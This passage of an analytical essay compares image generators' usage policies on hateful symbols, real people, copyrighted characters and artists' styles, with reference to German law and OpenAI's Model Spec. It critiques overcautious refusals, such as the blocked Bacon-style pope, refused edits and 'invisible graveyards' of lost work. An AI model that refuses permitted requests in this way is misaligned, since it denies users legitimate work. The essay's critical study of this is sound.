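A change in a policy's wording may not change how it is enforced. An earlier version of Google's usage policy forbade "promoting or generating" violent extremism or terrorist content. "Generating" could cover a neutral picture of a terrorist attack, which the current word, "facilitates", does not, so the rule appears looser. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the revision as simpler language that introduced no new policies and left enforcement as it was. The revision did add exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. If enforcement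 stayed the same, Google had presumably already been allowing history lessons that the earlier wording seemed to forbid.

An endorsement rule is also difficult to apply because it must be clear whose endorsement counts. A Nazi recruitment poster from 1936 plainly promotes Nazism, but a historian who prints it in a textbook doesn't. Adobe's policy defines extremist content as material that promotes or supports violence for extreme goals, and makes exceptions for documentary material, fine art and news. These exceptions would be redundant if the rule applied only to the user's attitude, since a documentary-maker who condemns Nazism is not promoting it. They are useful when the picture endorses Nazism but the person showing it does not, as with the poster. The same problem arises when a student asks an image generator for a poster in the style of 1936 to analyze in class.

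### From "hateful symbols" to swastikas in context

OpenAI once had a depiction rule for symbols. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) reproduces the July 2022 content policy for DALL·E 2, then OpenAI's image generator. The policy barred users from making images that were "not G-rated or that could cause harm". G is the American film rating for all ages, so even adults could only make images suitable for small children. The list of banned content began with "hateful symbols" and also included violent acts, bodily fluids, politicians and people with health problems. The policy had no exception for art or history, so both the horror scene and the Berlin flag would have broken it.

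Grimm first asked DALL·E for a crucified pope as Francis Bacon might have painted him. DALL·E returned a warning that the request might break the policy and that further violations could lead to suspension. Bacon painted both crucifixions and screaming popes, so the request was ordinary for anyone who knows his work. Grimm argues that OpenAI was mainly protecting its own reputation, because pictures about politics or health are mostly harmless and a democracy needs them. The text of the policy supports this argument better than the incident does, because the warning did not specify which rule was at issue. The software may have reacted to the violence, to the pope as a public figure, or to something else.

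By March 2025 OpenAI said users could instead generate hateful symbols in a "critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", as long as they did not clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas. The company kept stronger protections against extremist content for users it believed to be under 18. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang also mentioned cultural contexts and said OpenAI was still working on ways to detect misuse.

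The cultural contexts matter because the swastika is thousands of years older than the Nazi party. Its name comes from a Sanskrit word for well-being, and it is a sacred or lucky sign for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains. Hindu families draw it on doorsteps and print it on wedding invitations, and Japanese maps use a version of it to mark Buddhist temples. A ban on the shape would stop a Hindu from making a Diwali card with a swastika on it. A filter can't rely on which way the arms turn, since many Hindu swastikas turn the same way as the Nazi one. It has to check the rest of the picture, such as whether the swastika is black and tilted on a white disc or surrounded by oil lamps and marigolds.

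The cause of the change is harder to establish. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed to competition from Grok, which had almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". The timing fits, but the article offers no direct evidence that either influenced OpenAI. A fall in uplift is an unlikely cause, because Stable Diffusion had been available since August 2022, more than two and a half years before OpenAI announced its new rule.

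Google and Midjourney have no specific clause on symbols. Gemini's guidelines on hate concern statements that dehumanise people or call for discrimination, so they do not cover a swastika flag hanging from a building in a street scene. In practice, Google has not treated the Nazi period as off limits. It paused Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 after the software had drawn black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943, but it apologised for the historical inaccuracy, not for the uniforms. Midjourney's rule on offensive content covers images that "can be viewed" as racist. A swastika certainly can be, so whether the flag is allowed depends on how literally a moderator takes those words.

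Meta has long removed hate groups' symbols from its networks unless the post condemns the group or discusses it neutrally. Its rule resembles OpenAI's but has the opposite default. OpenAI's wording allows an unexplained picture of a hate group's flag as neutral, while Meta requires the user to supply some context.

### How German law handles the same symbol

Germany has judged the use of swastikas by context for decades. Section 86a of its criminal code makes it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to distribute or publicly use the symbols of banned organisations, including Nazi flags, slogans and salutes. The law exempts uses that serve art, science, teaching, civic education, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. A court therefore has to decide whether the sign stands for a banned organisation, whether someone distributed it or used it in public,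 and what purpose the use served.

A history teacher in Munich can legally generate the Berlin flag for a lesson because, although it is a Nazi symbol, teaching is an exempt purpose. If the teacher never shows the picture to anyone, there is also no public use to punish, though making such material in order to distribute it is an offence unless the exemption applies. A Diwali card passes at the first question, whether the symbol is a Nazi one, because the swastika on it does not stand for the Nazi party.

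German courts have also read the offence narrowly. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a mail-order trader who sold badges with crossed-out swastikas. The court considered what the badges themselves would convey to a stranger, and found that anyone could see at once that they rejected Nazism. The trader therefore didn't need the exemption for art or teaching.

For years, publishers removed swastikas from the German editions of video games in which players fight Nazis, although films on the same subject kept them. The criminal code already had an exemption for art, but the body that sets age ratings for games did not apply it to them. In 2018 it began to assess games case by case, and some were then released with the symbols intact, even though the law's exemptions had not changed. Until then, nobody had been willing to judge the context, so publishers took the safe course and treated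 a rule against endorsing extremism as a rule against depicting it. An AI company that fears bad press has the same incentive.

The German law matters directly for SpaceXSI because the company's usage policy bars content that is illegal in "the relevant jurisdiction". The same picture could therefore be acceptable in Texas but breach the policy in Bavaria if the user posts it without an exempt purpose. The law gives the other providers little reason to refuse the Berlin flag in a private chat, because even this law, one of the world's strictest on the subject, is aimed at public use and distribution.

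### Can uplift justify either ban?

Generated gore adds hardly any risk of real violence, because a picture of severed limbs doesn't help anyone injure people. The exception is a realistic picture that passes for evidence, such as a fake photograph of a massacre in a real war, which could inflame people who believe it. Generators make such fakes quicker to produce and more convincing. That supports a rule against realistic images of invented atrocities, but not a ban on blood in oil paintings. OpenAI's limit on photorealistic violence comes close to such a rule.

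Uplift seems even weaker at first sight for the swastika. The generator adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to show the symbol, since a child can draw one with a pencil and archives hold thousands of photographs of Nazi flags.

An image generator does, however, make it much easier to produce propaganda in bulk. Research by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague (ICCT, 2024) found that far-right users had exploited AI tools to spread harmful content faster. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, warned of a "potential deluge" of material in *Six Pressing Questions We Must Ask About Generative AI*. Volume also makes moderation harder. Social networks recognise known propaganda by comparing each upload with a database of digital fingerprints, and a generator can produce thousands of variants that don't match any of them.

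A ban on the symbol would add little lasting protection to a ban on endorsement if propagandists adapted to it. In an invented example, a propagandist asks for 5,000 recruitment posters, 2,000 of them with a swastika. A filter for endorsement misses 10 per cent, so 500 posters get through, 200 of them with the symbol. A perfect ban on swastikas would stop those 200, but the propagandist could then drop the symbol, as people who want to stay on mainstream networks often do already, and the ban would stop nothing. It would still block history teachers' images and Diwali cards that include a swastika. A limit on volume would address mass production more directly, because an account asking for 5,000 versions of a poster is easy to distinguish from a teacher asking for one street scene.

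A better objection to an endorsement rule is that images can lose their context. A company may allow the Berlin street scene because the user says it is for a lesson, but the user may be lying, or someone may later crop out everything but the flag, add a slogan and post it. Any rule that relies on stated purpose has these weaknesses. But someone can crop a genuine photograph from 1936 just as easily, and it carries more authority. The generator's advantage is that it can make the scene more attractive than it was, with golden light and adoring crowds. A company can refuse that kind of glorification by judging the picture itself, whatever the user says about it.

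Checks at the moment of creation can't catch all misuse. A neutral picture of a swastika flag becomes a threat when someone sends it to a Jewish colleague, but the prompt and the picture may show no sign of this. OpenAI acknowledges that users may find ways to harass people that only the recipient would recognise, and it relies on reports from the public to learn of them. German courts have an easier task because they can judge each use separately, exempting a teacher who shows the flag in class but not a pupil who crops the picture and posts it with a slogan.

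## The written rules on real people and copyrighted characters

Companies have to judge pictures of a battle or a swastika by what they show and what they are for, because nobody can give permission for them. A real person or the owner of a film character can give permission, so the rules have to specify whose consent the user needs and who must act. An opt-in rule requires the user to get permission first, while an opt-out rule allows the picture until the person or owner objects.

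Microsoft has the strictest wording. It tells Copilot users not to create or edit images of others without their permission, gives deepfakes as an example, and makes no exception for politicians or satire. Most of the other companies object to a picture of a real person only if it meets a further condition, such as deceiving people.

The table applies six companies' written rules to the last four test requests. It assumes that the user types the request without uploading a photograph, and that the leader, the artist and Disney, which owns Darth Vader, have not given permission.

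| Provider | Objection to a picture of a real person | Photorealistic arrest of a leader? | Mocking cartoon of the leader? | Darth Vader at a party? | Living artist's style? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No permission | No | No, read literally | Only if lawful | Yes |
| OpenAI | No consent, and it "could confuse authenticity" | No | Yes | Only if lawful | No, under a 2025 rule |
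| Google | It deceives or insults | Only if not meant to deceive | Probably, as art | Only if lawful | Yes |
| Midjourney | It could harm, or is "offensive or inflammatory" | No | Probably not | No specific rule | Yes |
| SpaceXSI | It impersonates deceptively, defames or shows a "false light" | Probably not | Yes, where legal | Only if lawful | Yes |
| Adobe | It deceives harmfully or breaches privacy or publicity rights | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes |

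### Deception, confusion and insult

Google's rule depends on what the user is trying to do. Google forbids impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Someone who posts the fake arrest with a caption calling it AI-generated has disclosed the fact and is deceiving nobody, so the picture is acceptable. (Impersonation is an odd word for a fake arrest anyway, since nobody is speaking in the leader's name. Google's bans on deceptive actions and on misleading claims about government fit the case better, but they also concern deception.)

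OpenAI's rule depends on what a viewer might believe. If someone reposts the arrest picture without its caption, people could be confused about whether it is authentic, even though its maker was honest. This seems the better test for an image generator, because software can check a picture much more easily than an intention. The drawback is that some people need realistic pictures but don't want to fool anyone, such as a film director planning a scene about a president's downfall.

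Neither test protects someone from a humiliating picture that is obviously artificial. In March 2025 the White House used the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company, for an image of a crying woman being deported (University of Sydney, 2025). No viewer would mistake the cartoon for a photograph, but it turned a real woman's distress into a meme. Microsoft's permission rule covers a picture like this. So does Midjourney's ban on images of real people that someone could use to harass or harm them, at least if a moderator sees the picture as harassment. A company that wanted only to prevent harm to the person depicted would need a rule like these in addition to any rule on deception.

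Midjourney goes further and bars "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". This could cover good political cartoons, which inflame someone almost by design. An image doesn't have to deceive or harm anyone to break the rule, and Midjourney lists it with racist and disturbing content under "Safe For Work", so it seems meant more to avoid offence than to protect public figures. It also gives public figures more protection from ridicule than private people get, though most people would say a president has to put up with more ridicule than a neighbour.

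Google's policy has a similar problem. It forbids content that facilitates "the insulting of others", which on its own would rule out most caricature. The mocking cartoon is probably acceptable only because Google may make exceptions for art or for substantial public benefit.

SpaceXSI takes its terms from American law. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. False light, which many American states recognise, is publicity that gives a misleading and highly offensive impression of a person, whether or not their reputation suffers. A fake photograph of an arrest can meet both definitions, but a cartoon usually meets neither because it makes no factual claim that anyone would believe. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court rejected a preacher's claim over a parody advertisement in which he recalled having drunken sex with his mother.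 No reasonable reader could have taken the parody as fact.

A rule based on law has different results in different countries, as with the Nazi flag in Bavaria. Thailand punishes insults to its king with up to 15 years in prison. SpaceXSI's policy is among the most permissive about satire in Texas, but it forbids illegal uses, so it forbids a mocking cartoon of the Thai king in Bangkok. Google and Adobe also forbid illegal uses, so their policies forbid the cartoon there too. Harm to the king can't explain why the same cartoon should be acceptable in Texas but not in Bangkok.

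Adobe's rules are the hardest to apply to the arrest picture. Adobe bars deceptive content that "could lead to real-world harm", which a fake arrest might do if it moved markets or started a riot. It also bars impersonation, but lists it with false profile information, which suggests the rule is aimed at users who pretend to be someone else. Otherwise, whether the picture is allowed depends on privacy and publicity rights. The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name and appearance, and American courts rarely let a politician use it against satire.

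### Elections

Nearly every policy prohibits a fake photograph of a flooded polling station meant to keep voters at home. Microsoft has a separate rule on deceptive AI content about elections, and Google's ban on misleading claims covers democratic processes. SpaceXSI and Adobe have no election clause, but SpaceXSI forbids fabricating evidence or other information, and Adobe's rule on harmful deception should also cover the photograph.

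The companies disagree about whether people may use their tools for honest campaigning. Suppose a school board candidate wants a poster of herself reading to children. She consents to it, and it deceives nobody. Midjourney would still prohibit it, because its users may not make images for political campaigns or "to try to influence the outcome of an election". OpenAI would too, since it bans political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference. Google, SpaceXSI and Adobe have no rule against it.

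The best explanation for a ban on this poster is probably that the companies don't want to appear to take sides. A total ban spares them from deciding which campaign pictures are misleading, a decision that half the voters would resent. Harm to the depicted person doesn't explain the ban. Uplift explains it slightly better, because a campaign could use a generator to make a different poster for every street, but ordinary design software already produces candidates' posters in minutes.

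The ban is especially awkward for OpenAI, which listed satirical and political speech among the benefits when it began to allow pictures of public figures in March 2025. A student may presumably generate a cartoon of a senator for a blog, but the senator's opponent may not generate the same cartoon for a campaign leaflet. A filter that checks only the prompt and the picture can't apply this distinction unless the opponent mentions the leaflet. Midjourney's wording is broader and would also prohibit the student's cartoon if it appeared shortly before a vote and the student hoped it would change some minds.

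### OpenAI's two rules on consent

In 2023, ChatGPT removed public figures' names when it rewrote users' prompts for the image generator, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. With its March 2025 generator, OpenAI switched to an opt-out policy. It allowed images of adult public figures unless they asked OpenAI to stop, but still sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors.

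OpenAI's July 2025 guidance combined this opt-out with a much stricter rule that users needed "explicit consent" to edit a picture of any real person. Public figures whom the software could draw from a written description had to fill in a form to prevent it. A user who uploaded a press photo of a president and asked for a caricature therefore needed the president's consent, but a user who typed the president's name did not, even if both got the same drawing.

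OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, its list of legal documents, doesn't include that guidance, although it includes similar guidance for Operator, a tool that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, the current help page, explains how to upload and edit a picture but gives no rule about the people in it.

The split nevertheless survives in other documents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, let users upload pictures but forbid them to use this feature to reproduce anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights". For typed requests, the usage policy requires consent only when the result could confuse people about its authenticity. A photorealistic picture of a real person therefore needs consent either way, and the split now matters mainly for cartoons and other pictures that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Neither document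 offers public figures an opt-out.

The new wording is more sensible for edits that remove someone from a photo. Under the 2025 guidance, a tourist who wanted to erase a stranger from a holiday photo needed the stranger's consent, because the photo depicted a real person. The service terms restrict only reproducing a likeness, so they don't require consent to erase someone.

How a user makes the request may be a reasonable proxy for harm, although it is a poor direct guide, because the leader's interests are the same whether the user types a name or uploads a photo. An image model can draw a president from a name alone, but a user who wants a picture of a neighbour has to upload a photo. A strict rule for uploads therefore mostly protects private people and still allows satire of the powerful. It also spares OpenAI from deciding who is famous. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*,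 Joanne Jang wrote that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough" and preferred an opt-out list on which people could decide for themselves.

That list was a worse idea than the rule on uploads, at least for political satire. If OpenAI allowed pictures of public figures partly for the sake of satire, it made little sense to let the targets block it. A regional newsreader whose face the model can reproduce has a better claim to protection than a head of state, but she may never hear that the opt-out form exists, while a head of state has staff who can fill it in.

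An invented example shows how much the default matters. Suppose a model can draw 20,000 people from memory, 6,000 of them would object if asked, and only one person in 20 ever fills in a form to opt in or out. Under opt-out, 300 of the objectors register, and users can still draw the other 5,700. Under opt-in, 700 of the 14,000 willing people register, and users can't draw the other 13,300. Opt-in is the better default for fake photographs, where a mistake can badly hurt someone. For cartoons, opt-out (or no veto at all) seems better, because the main harm from a mistake is lost satire.

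OpenAI did use opt-in for Sora. By March 2026, it was trying to block public figures unless they had registered their own likeness, and users who uploaded photographs of friends had to attest that the friends had agreed. OpenAI said it made Sora's policies stricter than those for image generation because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound. Uplift predicts this difference, since a moving, talking fake is more useful to a forger than a still one.

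After complaints about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI announced that a dead person's representatives or estate owners could opt out by asking it not to use that person's likeness (Fortune, 2025). Fortune noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would decide who was a public or historical figure, a judgement Jang had hoped to avoid.

When OpenAI released its image generator in March 2025, it barred users from editing realistic photographs of children, even with a parent's consent. To enforce the ban, it built a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on almost 4,000 images, the classifier identified 97 per cent of the realistic pictures of children, but about a fifth of the pictures it gave that label showed something else. Some young-looking adults would therefore have been unable to edit their own photographs.

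### What the law protects

Permission to draw a character has to come from its owner, usually a company. Copyright protects a particular expression of an idea and leaves the idea itself free for everyone to use. A masked villain in a black cape is an idea, and Darth Vader, with his flared helmet, grilled mask and chest panel, is one expression of it. American courts can protect a character like him separately from the films he appears in.

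The test for whether copyright protects a character comes from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile. The court asked whether a character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, whether it is recognisable wherever it appears, and whether it is especially distinctive. The Batmobile passed, and Darth Vader would pass easily. An image generator can therefore infringe the copyright in Vader without copying any frame of *Star Wars*. The user may have a defence in fair use, an American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the owner's market. A picture for a child's bedroom wall is more likely to qualify than one on a party company's website.

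Copyright doesn't protect a style as such. Anyone may paint street scenes with thick outlines and flat colours, even if one artist made that look famous. The law is less clear when a picture also borrows the composition or details of a particular work. In a 1987 case, the artist Saul Steinberg won against Columbia Pictures over a film poster that closely resembled his well-known *New Yorker* cover of the world as seen from Manhattan. The judge treated the similar style as part of what the studio had copied. So "a street scene in Steinberg's style" is probably lawful, while "Steinberg's view from Ninth Avenue, but of Chicago" may not be.

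Unlike copyright, trademark law protects the names, logos and images that tell buyers whose product they are buying, and the protection can last as long as the owner keeps using them. The US copyright on the earliest version of Mickey Mouse expired in 2024, but Disney still has trademarks in Mickey, so a toymaker could not put him on a box in a way that suggested Disney had made the toys. A private picture of Vader at a party is unlikely to raise a trademark problem, but using it to advertise the party company might.

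### Rules that restate the law and a rule about prompts

Google forbids content that violates intellectual property rights, and SpaceXSI forbids violating copyright or trademark law. These clauses add nothing to the law. A parent who wants Darth Vader on an invitation learns only that the picture must be legal, and would need a lawyer to find out whether it is. Companies almost certainly include such clauses to limit their legal exposure, and the clauses also make the user responsible for infringement.

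Adobe is more specific, saying that prohibited uses may include typing prompts "designed to generate copyrighted, trademarked, or otherwise infringing content" and uploading a reference picture that contains someone else's copyrighted material. The parent who types "Darth Vader" has written such a prompt. Adobe can apply this rule before generating a picture and without deciding whether the invitation would be fair use, because software can find a character's name in a prompt much more easily than it can assess a fair use defence.

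The convenience means blocking some lawful pictures, including parodies. Adobe's clause on reference pictures is even broader if we take it literally, because nearly every recent photograph belongs to whoever took it. Someone who uploads a snapshot his sister took has uploaded a third party's copyrighted content. Adobe surely doesn't mean to punish him, and the word "may" allows it not to.

Like Adobe, OpenAI and Microsoft have rules that cover more than the finished picture. OpenAI bans "attempts to infringe", though in a clause mostly about breaking into other people's systems. Microsoft's *The New Bing*, a set of terms for its search engine and image tool, also covers attempts, as well as how and why a user gets the software to generate something. Adobe's rule is the clearest to an ordinary reader because it explicitly mentions prompts.

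Midjourney's guidelines have no specific rule on copyrighted characters such as Darth Vader, even though Disney and Universal have sued the company over them. The guidelines do bar users from making images for illegal activity and from publicly reposting one another's creations without permission.

### Living artists and studios

OpenAI is the only one of the six with a written rule on style. In its March 2025 report, it described a "conservative approach" in response to concerns in the creative community and announced that it would refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. Within days, Ghibli-style pictures had spread widely online. OpenAI then said in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that it "permits broader studio styles".

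Copyright can't explain OpenAI's distinction, since it protects neither an artist's style nor a studio's. It also doesn't explain why the refusal covers only living artists. In most of Europe, copyright in a painting lasts for 70 years after the painter's death, so Picasso's works are protected there until the end of 2043, but OpenAI's refusal doesn't cover his style.

A concern for artists' livelihoods explains the rule better, because only a living illustrator can lose commissions to a machine that imitates her. An expert quoted by GZERO Media said some courts might count it against fair use if a picture was meant to substitute for a specific artist's work, so the rule may rest on both harm and legal exposure. But a studio also employs living artists, and cheap imitations could take work from them too. The harm may differ only in degree, since a single illustrator has only one style to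 sell, while a studio also earns money from its films and characters.

Studio Ghibli is an especially difficult case for OpenAI's distinction because people associate its look so closely with one living artist, its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’* described the flood of pictures as in the style of both the studio and Miyazaki. Under OpenAI's wording, ChatGPT should refuse a picture "in the style of Hayao Miyazaki" but may produce one "in the style of Studio Ghibli", although the two requests could easily result in the same picture. As with uploads and typed names, the outcome depends on how the user asks. The proxy is worse here because users can get around the rule that protects the artist by naming his studio.

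The software didn't apply even this distinction consistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reported that some requests for Ghibli-style pictures produced copyright warnings and others produced the pictures. The warnings may have come from the chatbot's tendencies rather than from a decision by OpenAI.

The blog post *OpenAI and the Flexible Copyright* offered a more cynical explanation for why ChatGPT refused anything that hinted at *Star Wars* but readily imitated Ghibli. It speculated that OpenAI thought it had a better chance in court against smaller companies than against Disney or Nintendo. That is possible, but the post compares characters with a style, and the law treats the two differently, whoever owns them. A fairer test would compare Darth Vader with Totoro, a character from a Ghibli film. If ChatGPT drew Totoro but refused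 Vader, the size of the owner would be a more likely explanation.

It is uncertain how much of the rule on living artists remains. The current usage policy doesn't mention styles, and neither do OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the card for Images 2.5. But OpenAI had not abandoned the idea by March 2026, when Sora still blocked music that imitated living artists.

Even if well enforced, a refusal to accept prompts that name an illustrator would protect that illustrator only in part. A name saves the user from describing a style in detail, but a patient user can still ask for soft watercolour skies, round faces and overgrown gardens, and get something close. The refusal makes imitation slower and less exact but doesn't prevent it. Microsoft's early approach was an opt-out, which left it to artists to act. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its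 access* reported that the company promised to limit the use of an artist's work if the artist complained.

Adobe's guidelines have no rule against imitating an artist's style, except where a prompt is meant to produce infringing content. This is surprising, because the audience principle implies that a tool sold to artists would refuse such requests.

### Who pays if a picture infringes

Some companies promise to cover business customers whose pictures lead to a copyright claim. In its service terms, OpenAI makes this promise to companies that build on its models and to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, a category that includes its products for universities and healthcare. The promise doesn't extend to people with ordinary personal accounts. The Microsoft terms that ConductAtlas tracks refer to a Customer Copyright Commitment without setting out what it covers. Adobe and Google announced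 similar promises to business customers in 2023.

A company that has agreed to cover claims over infringing pictures has a reason to prevent them, which may be why Adobe's rule extends to the prompt. It can also limit which claims it covers. OpenAI's promise to pay doesn't apply if the customer switched off a safety feature, had no right to use the uploaded material, or altered the picture afterwards. It excludes trademark claims over the use of a picture in trade, so the party company with Vader in its advertisement would have to cover that part of Disney's claim itself. It also excludes customers who knew, or should have known, that the picture was likely to infringe, and someone who typed "Darth Vader" will find it hard to argue that they didn't know.

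## The reasons companies give for their rules

Usage policies consist mostly of prohibitions. If companies explain them at all, they do so elsewhere, in an employee's essay, a founder's chat messages, the opening lines of a help page or a warning to investors.

The reasons companies give for their rules are weak evidence of their motives. A company chooses which reasons to publish, knows that customers and regulators will read them, and often writes them after it has made the decision. Joanne Jang's essay *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* defended the rules for OpenAI's new image generator the week it launched. OpenAI lists legal and communications staff among the people who give input on its Model Spec, so the reasons in that document are presumably acceptable to lawyers and press officers.

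Published reasons are useful as commitments. A reason usually covers more cases than the rule it accompanies, so outsiders can check whether the company follows it even when doing so is inconvenient. An unflattering reason is more credible than a flattering one because a company gains little by inventing it.

### Jang's case for refusing less

Jang wanted OpenAI to move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to the narrower aim of preventing real-world harm. Part of her argument is that AI company employees shouldn't decide what everyone else may create, and that they are bad at it because every launch reveals uses nobody at the company had imagined, including some that seem obvious in hindsight.

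Jang's other main argument is that people rarely count what is lost through inaction. Staff would ask whether anyone really needed better memes when the same memes could hurt people. She thinks the question is flawed because it makes people justify small everyday pleasures against imagined worst cases. She mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards" for such losses, though she finds it too morbid. Economists use the phrase in debates over drug regulation for patients who die while a regulator is still considering the medicine that would have saved them. With an image generator, the losses are jokes, lessons and birthday cards that nobody makes because the software would refuse.

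Refusals do harm that nobody sees, as the comparison suggests. But a patient who takes a new drug also bears its risks, whereas when someone makes a picture of a colleague for fun, the colleague bears the risk. Other people's enjoyment of memes, however widespread, doesn't compensate a woman for a fake nude of her. Jang's argument is therefore strong for pictures of severed limbs, a Nazi flag in a street scene or a nude of an invented person, but weak for pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them. OpenAI's written rules mostly reflect this difference, since they require consent for intimate pictures and for likenesses that could pass as authentic.

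For "offensive" content, Jang says staff asked themselves whether their discomfort came from personal opinions and preferences or from a potential for real-world harm. This is close to Feinberg's distinction between offence and harm, applied to the rule-writers' own reactions. Jang writes that before the change, the model refused requests to make someone's eyes look more Asian or to make someone heavier, implying there was something offensive about looking Asian or being heavy.

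Jang's examples show that a refusal can be insulting, but they leave out whose photo is being edited. An illustrator who makes an invented character heavier harms nobody, but a teenager who does the same to a classmate's photo and posts the result may be bullying her. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance required consent for edits to pictures of real people. That rule dealt with the teenager's case better than Jang's question about discomfort does, because staff could feel no discomfort about the request and still be wrong to allow it.

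OpenAI also hasn't applied the test everywhere. Its filters for Images 2.5, released 18 months after the essay, are still meant to catch religious satire. Such satire could be called harmful as well as offensive, because people have committed murder over cartoons of Muhammad, but treating a violent reaction as harm done by the picture lets the most violent audience decide what everyone else may draw.

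Jang argues that a complete ban on hate symbols could erase "meaningful conversations and intellectual exploration". She says OpenAI created the opt-out list for public figures because it wanted its policies to apply to everyone regardless of status.

She makes an exception for minors, writing that OpenAI chose to "play it safe" whenever a decision involved younger users. In effect, OpenAI decides by the imagined worst case for anyone under 18, which is the reasoning she rejects for adults. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a fuller reason: teenagers have different developmental needs. That supports protecting young users, but a rule about children in pictures, such as the ban on editing realistic photographs of them, needs a separate argument about the depicted child. The exception is also awkward for swastikas, because OpenAI applied stronger protections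 against extremist content to users it believed were under 18, and a 15-year-old with history homework is a clear example of educational need.

### What the Model Spec adds

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* still has only one absolute ban, on sexual content involving minors, as the February version did. OpenAI says it keeps absolute bans this narrow to maximise users' freedom. The Spec also restricts erotica and extreme gore, explicitly including pictures, with exceptions for contexts such as science, history, news and art. OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since then, and its summaries of the revisions in the *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this restriction for adults.

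Under this wording, ChatGPT should paint the invented nude, because the rule limits erotica but allows art. It should also draw the horror scene, either because a few severed limbs aren't extreme gore or because the scene is fiction made for artistic reasons.

The Spec's hard rules have two levels of authority. "Root" rules are fixed, while OpenAI can vary "system" rules for a particular product or group of users. The bans on praising violent extremism and on hateful content are root rules, while the limit on erotica and gore is a system rule. Whether the model may produce erotica can therefore depend on who is asking, but the ban on praising terrorists applies to all users. OpenAI states this audience principle fairly openly, giving users' age as one reason for having the system level. It adds that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode", which it was exploring while keeping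 a hard line against sexual deepfakes.

The ban on hateful content fits OpenAI's account of root rules less well. OpenAI describes them as mostly preventing catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. A racist caricature of an invented person, made in an American's private chat and never shared, involves none of these. Reputation may explain the rule better, since the Spec ties OpenAI's "license to operate" to avoiding "legal and reputational harm". Two of the five candidate principles, legal exposure and brand, are therefore among OpenAI's stated aims. The admission is probably sincere, because it is unflattering.

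The Spec's uplift argument is that the model may translate, summarise or tidy up sensitive material a user supplies, because the user already has it, the added risk is minimal, and other tools could do the same job. Having the original matters much less for photographs, because the harm can come from the edit. Someone who uploads a colleague's holiday photo already has the photo, but not a version in which she is wearing a bikini. OpenAI addresses this by forbidding the model to add anything disallowed. However, it also wants the model to assume that users have permission to supply their material, so the colleague has to rely on the honesty of the person who is misusing her picture.

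One example in the Spec is hard to reconcile with Jang's argument about hate symbols. In it, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. A good answer quotes an antisemitic slogan, identifies it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, but an answer that only notes that the slogan was common in the 1930s breaks the rules. A picture of a Berlin street with a Nazi flag resembles the second answer because it shows the symbol without condemning it, yet OpenAI's 2025 rule for images allowed hateful symbols in neutral contexts.

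The best defence of the difference is that the slogan dehumanises people wherever it appears, while a flag can be part of an accurate street scene. That defence doesn't cover a student who wants a Nazi recruitment poster to analyse in class. ChatGPT could put a critical explanation next to the poster, but saving the picture would separate it from the explanation.

### Google and Microsoft: weighing harm against other values

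Jang's test would remove offence from Google's aim of avoiding "real-world harm or offence". Google at least follows its stated reason when it restricts fictional violence, but it doesn't explain whose offence counts in a private chat, or how much offence justifies a restriction.

Google's usage policy also allows exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Suppose a father wants a gory zombie on a birthday card for his adult son, who loves horror films. The card doesn't benefit the public, so it would qualify for an exception only if Google regarded it as art. Jang would count the son's amusement as a benefit in itself. Google's approach is better suited to a photorealistic image of a head of state being arrested, where it seems reasonable to require some benefit beyond the user's amusement.

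Microsoft says in *Policies*, its page of rules for consumer services, that it considers "privacy, freedom of speech, and access to information" when it enforces them. It also makes limited exceptions for news, education, science, research, art and "other societal values". Privacy is often a reason to refuse a picture that freedom of speech and access to information are reasons to allow, and Microsoft doesn't say which consideration takes priority.

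Copilot's rule against pictures of other people without their permission is hard to derive from these values. Privacy is a reason to require a neighbour's permission, but it is hardly a reason to require a president's permission for a mocking cartoon, and freedom of speech is a strong reason not to. The exception for art might allow the cartoon, but a user who reads only the Copilot rule wouldn't know the exception exists. The same exceptions could allow a teacher to make a picture of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination, which Image Creator's own policy forbids. Microsoft says extra policies may apply to some services but doesn't explain whether the general exceptions cover those policies too.

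Microsoft's reason for restricting gore doesn't cover everything that Image Creator bans. The company says "real-world violent content" can disturb, offend or even traumatise users. Trauma is a harm, so this is a stronger reason than offence alone, and it may apply to a fake massacre that viewers take for real. But it doesn't apply to an obviously fictional horror scene that the user asked for.

### Midjourney and the wish to avoid drama

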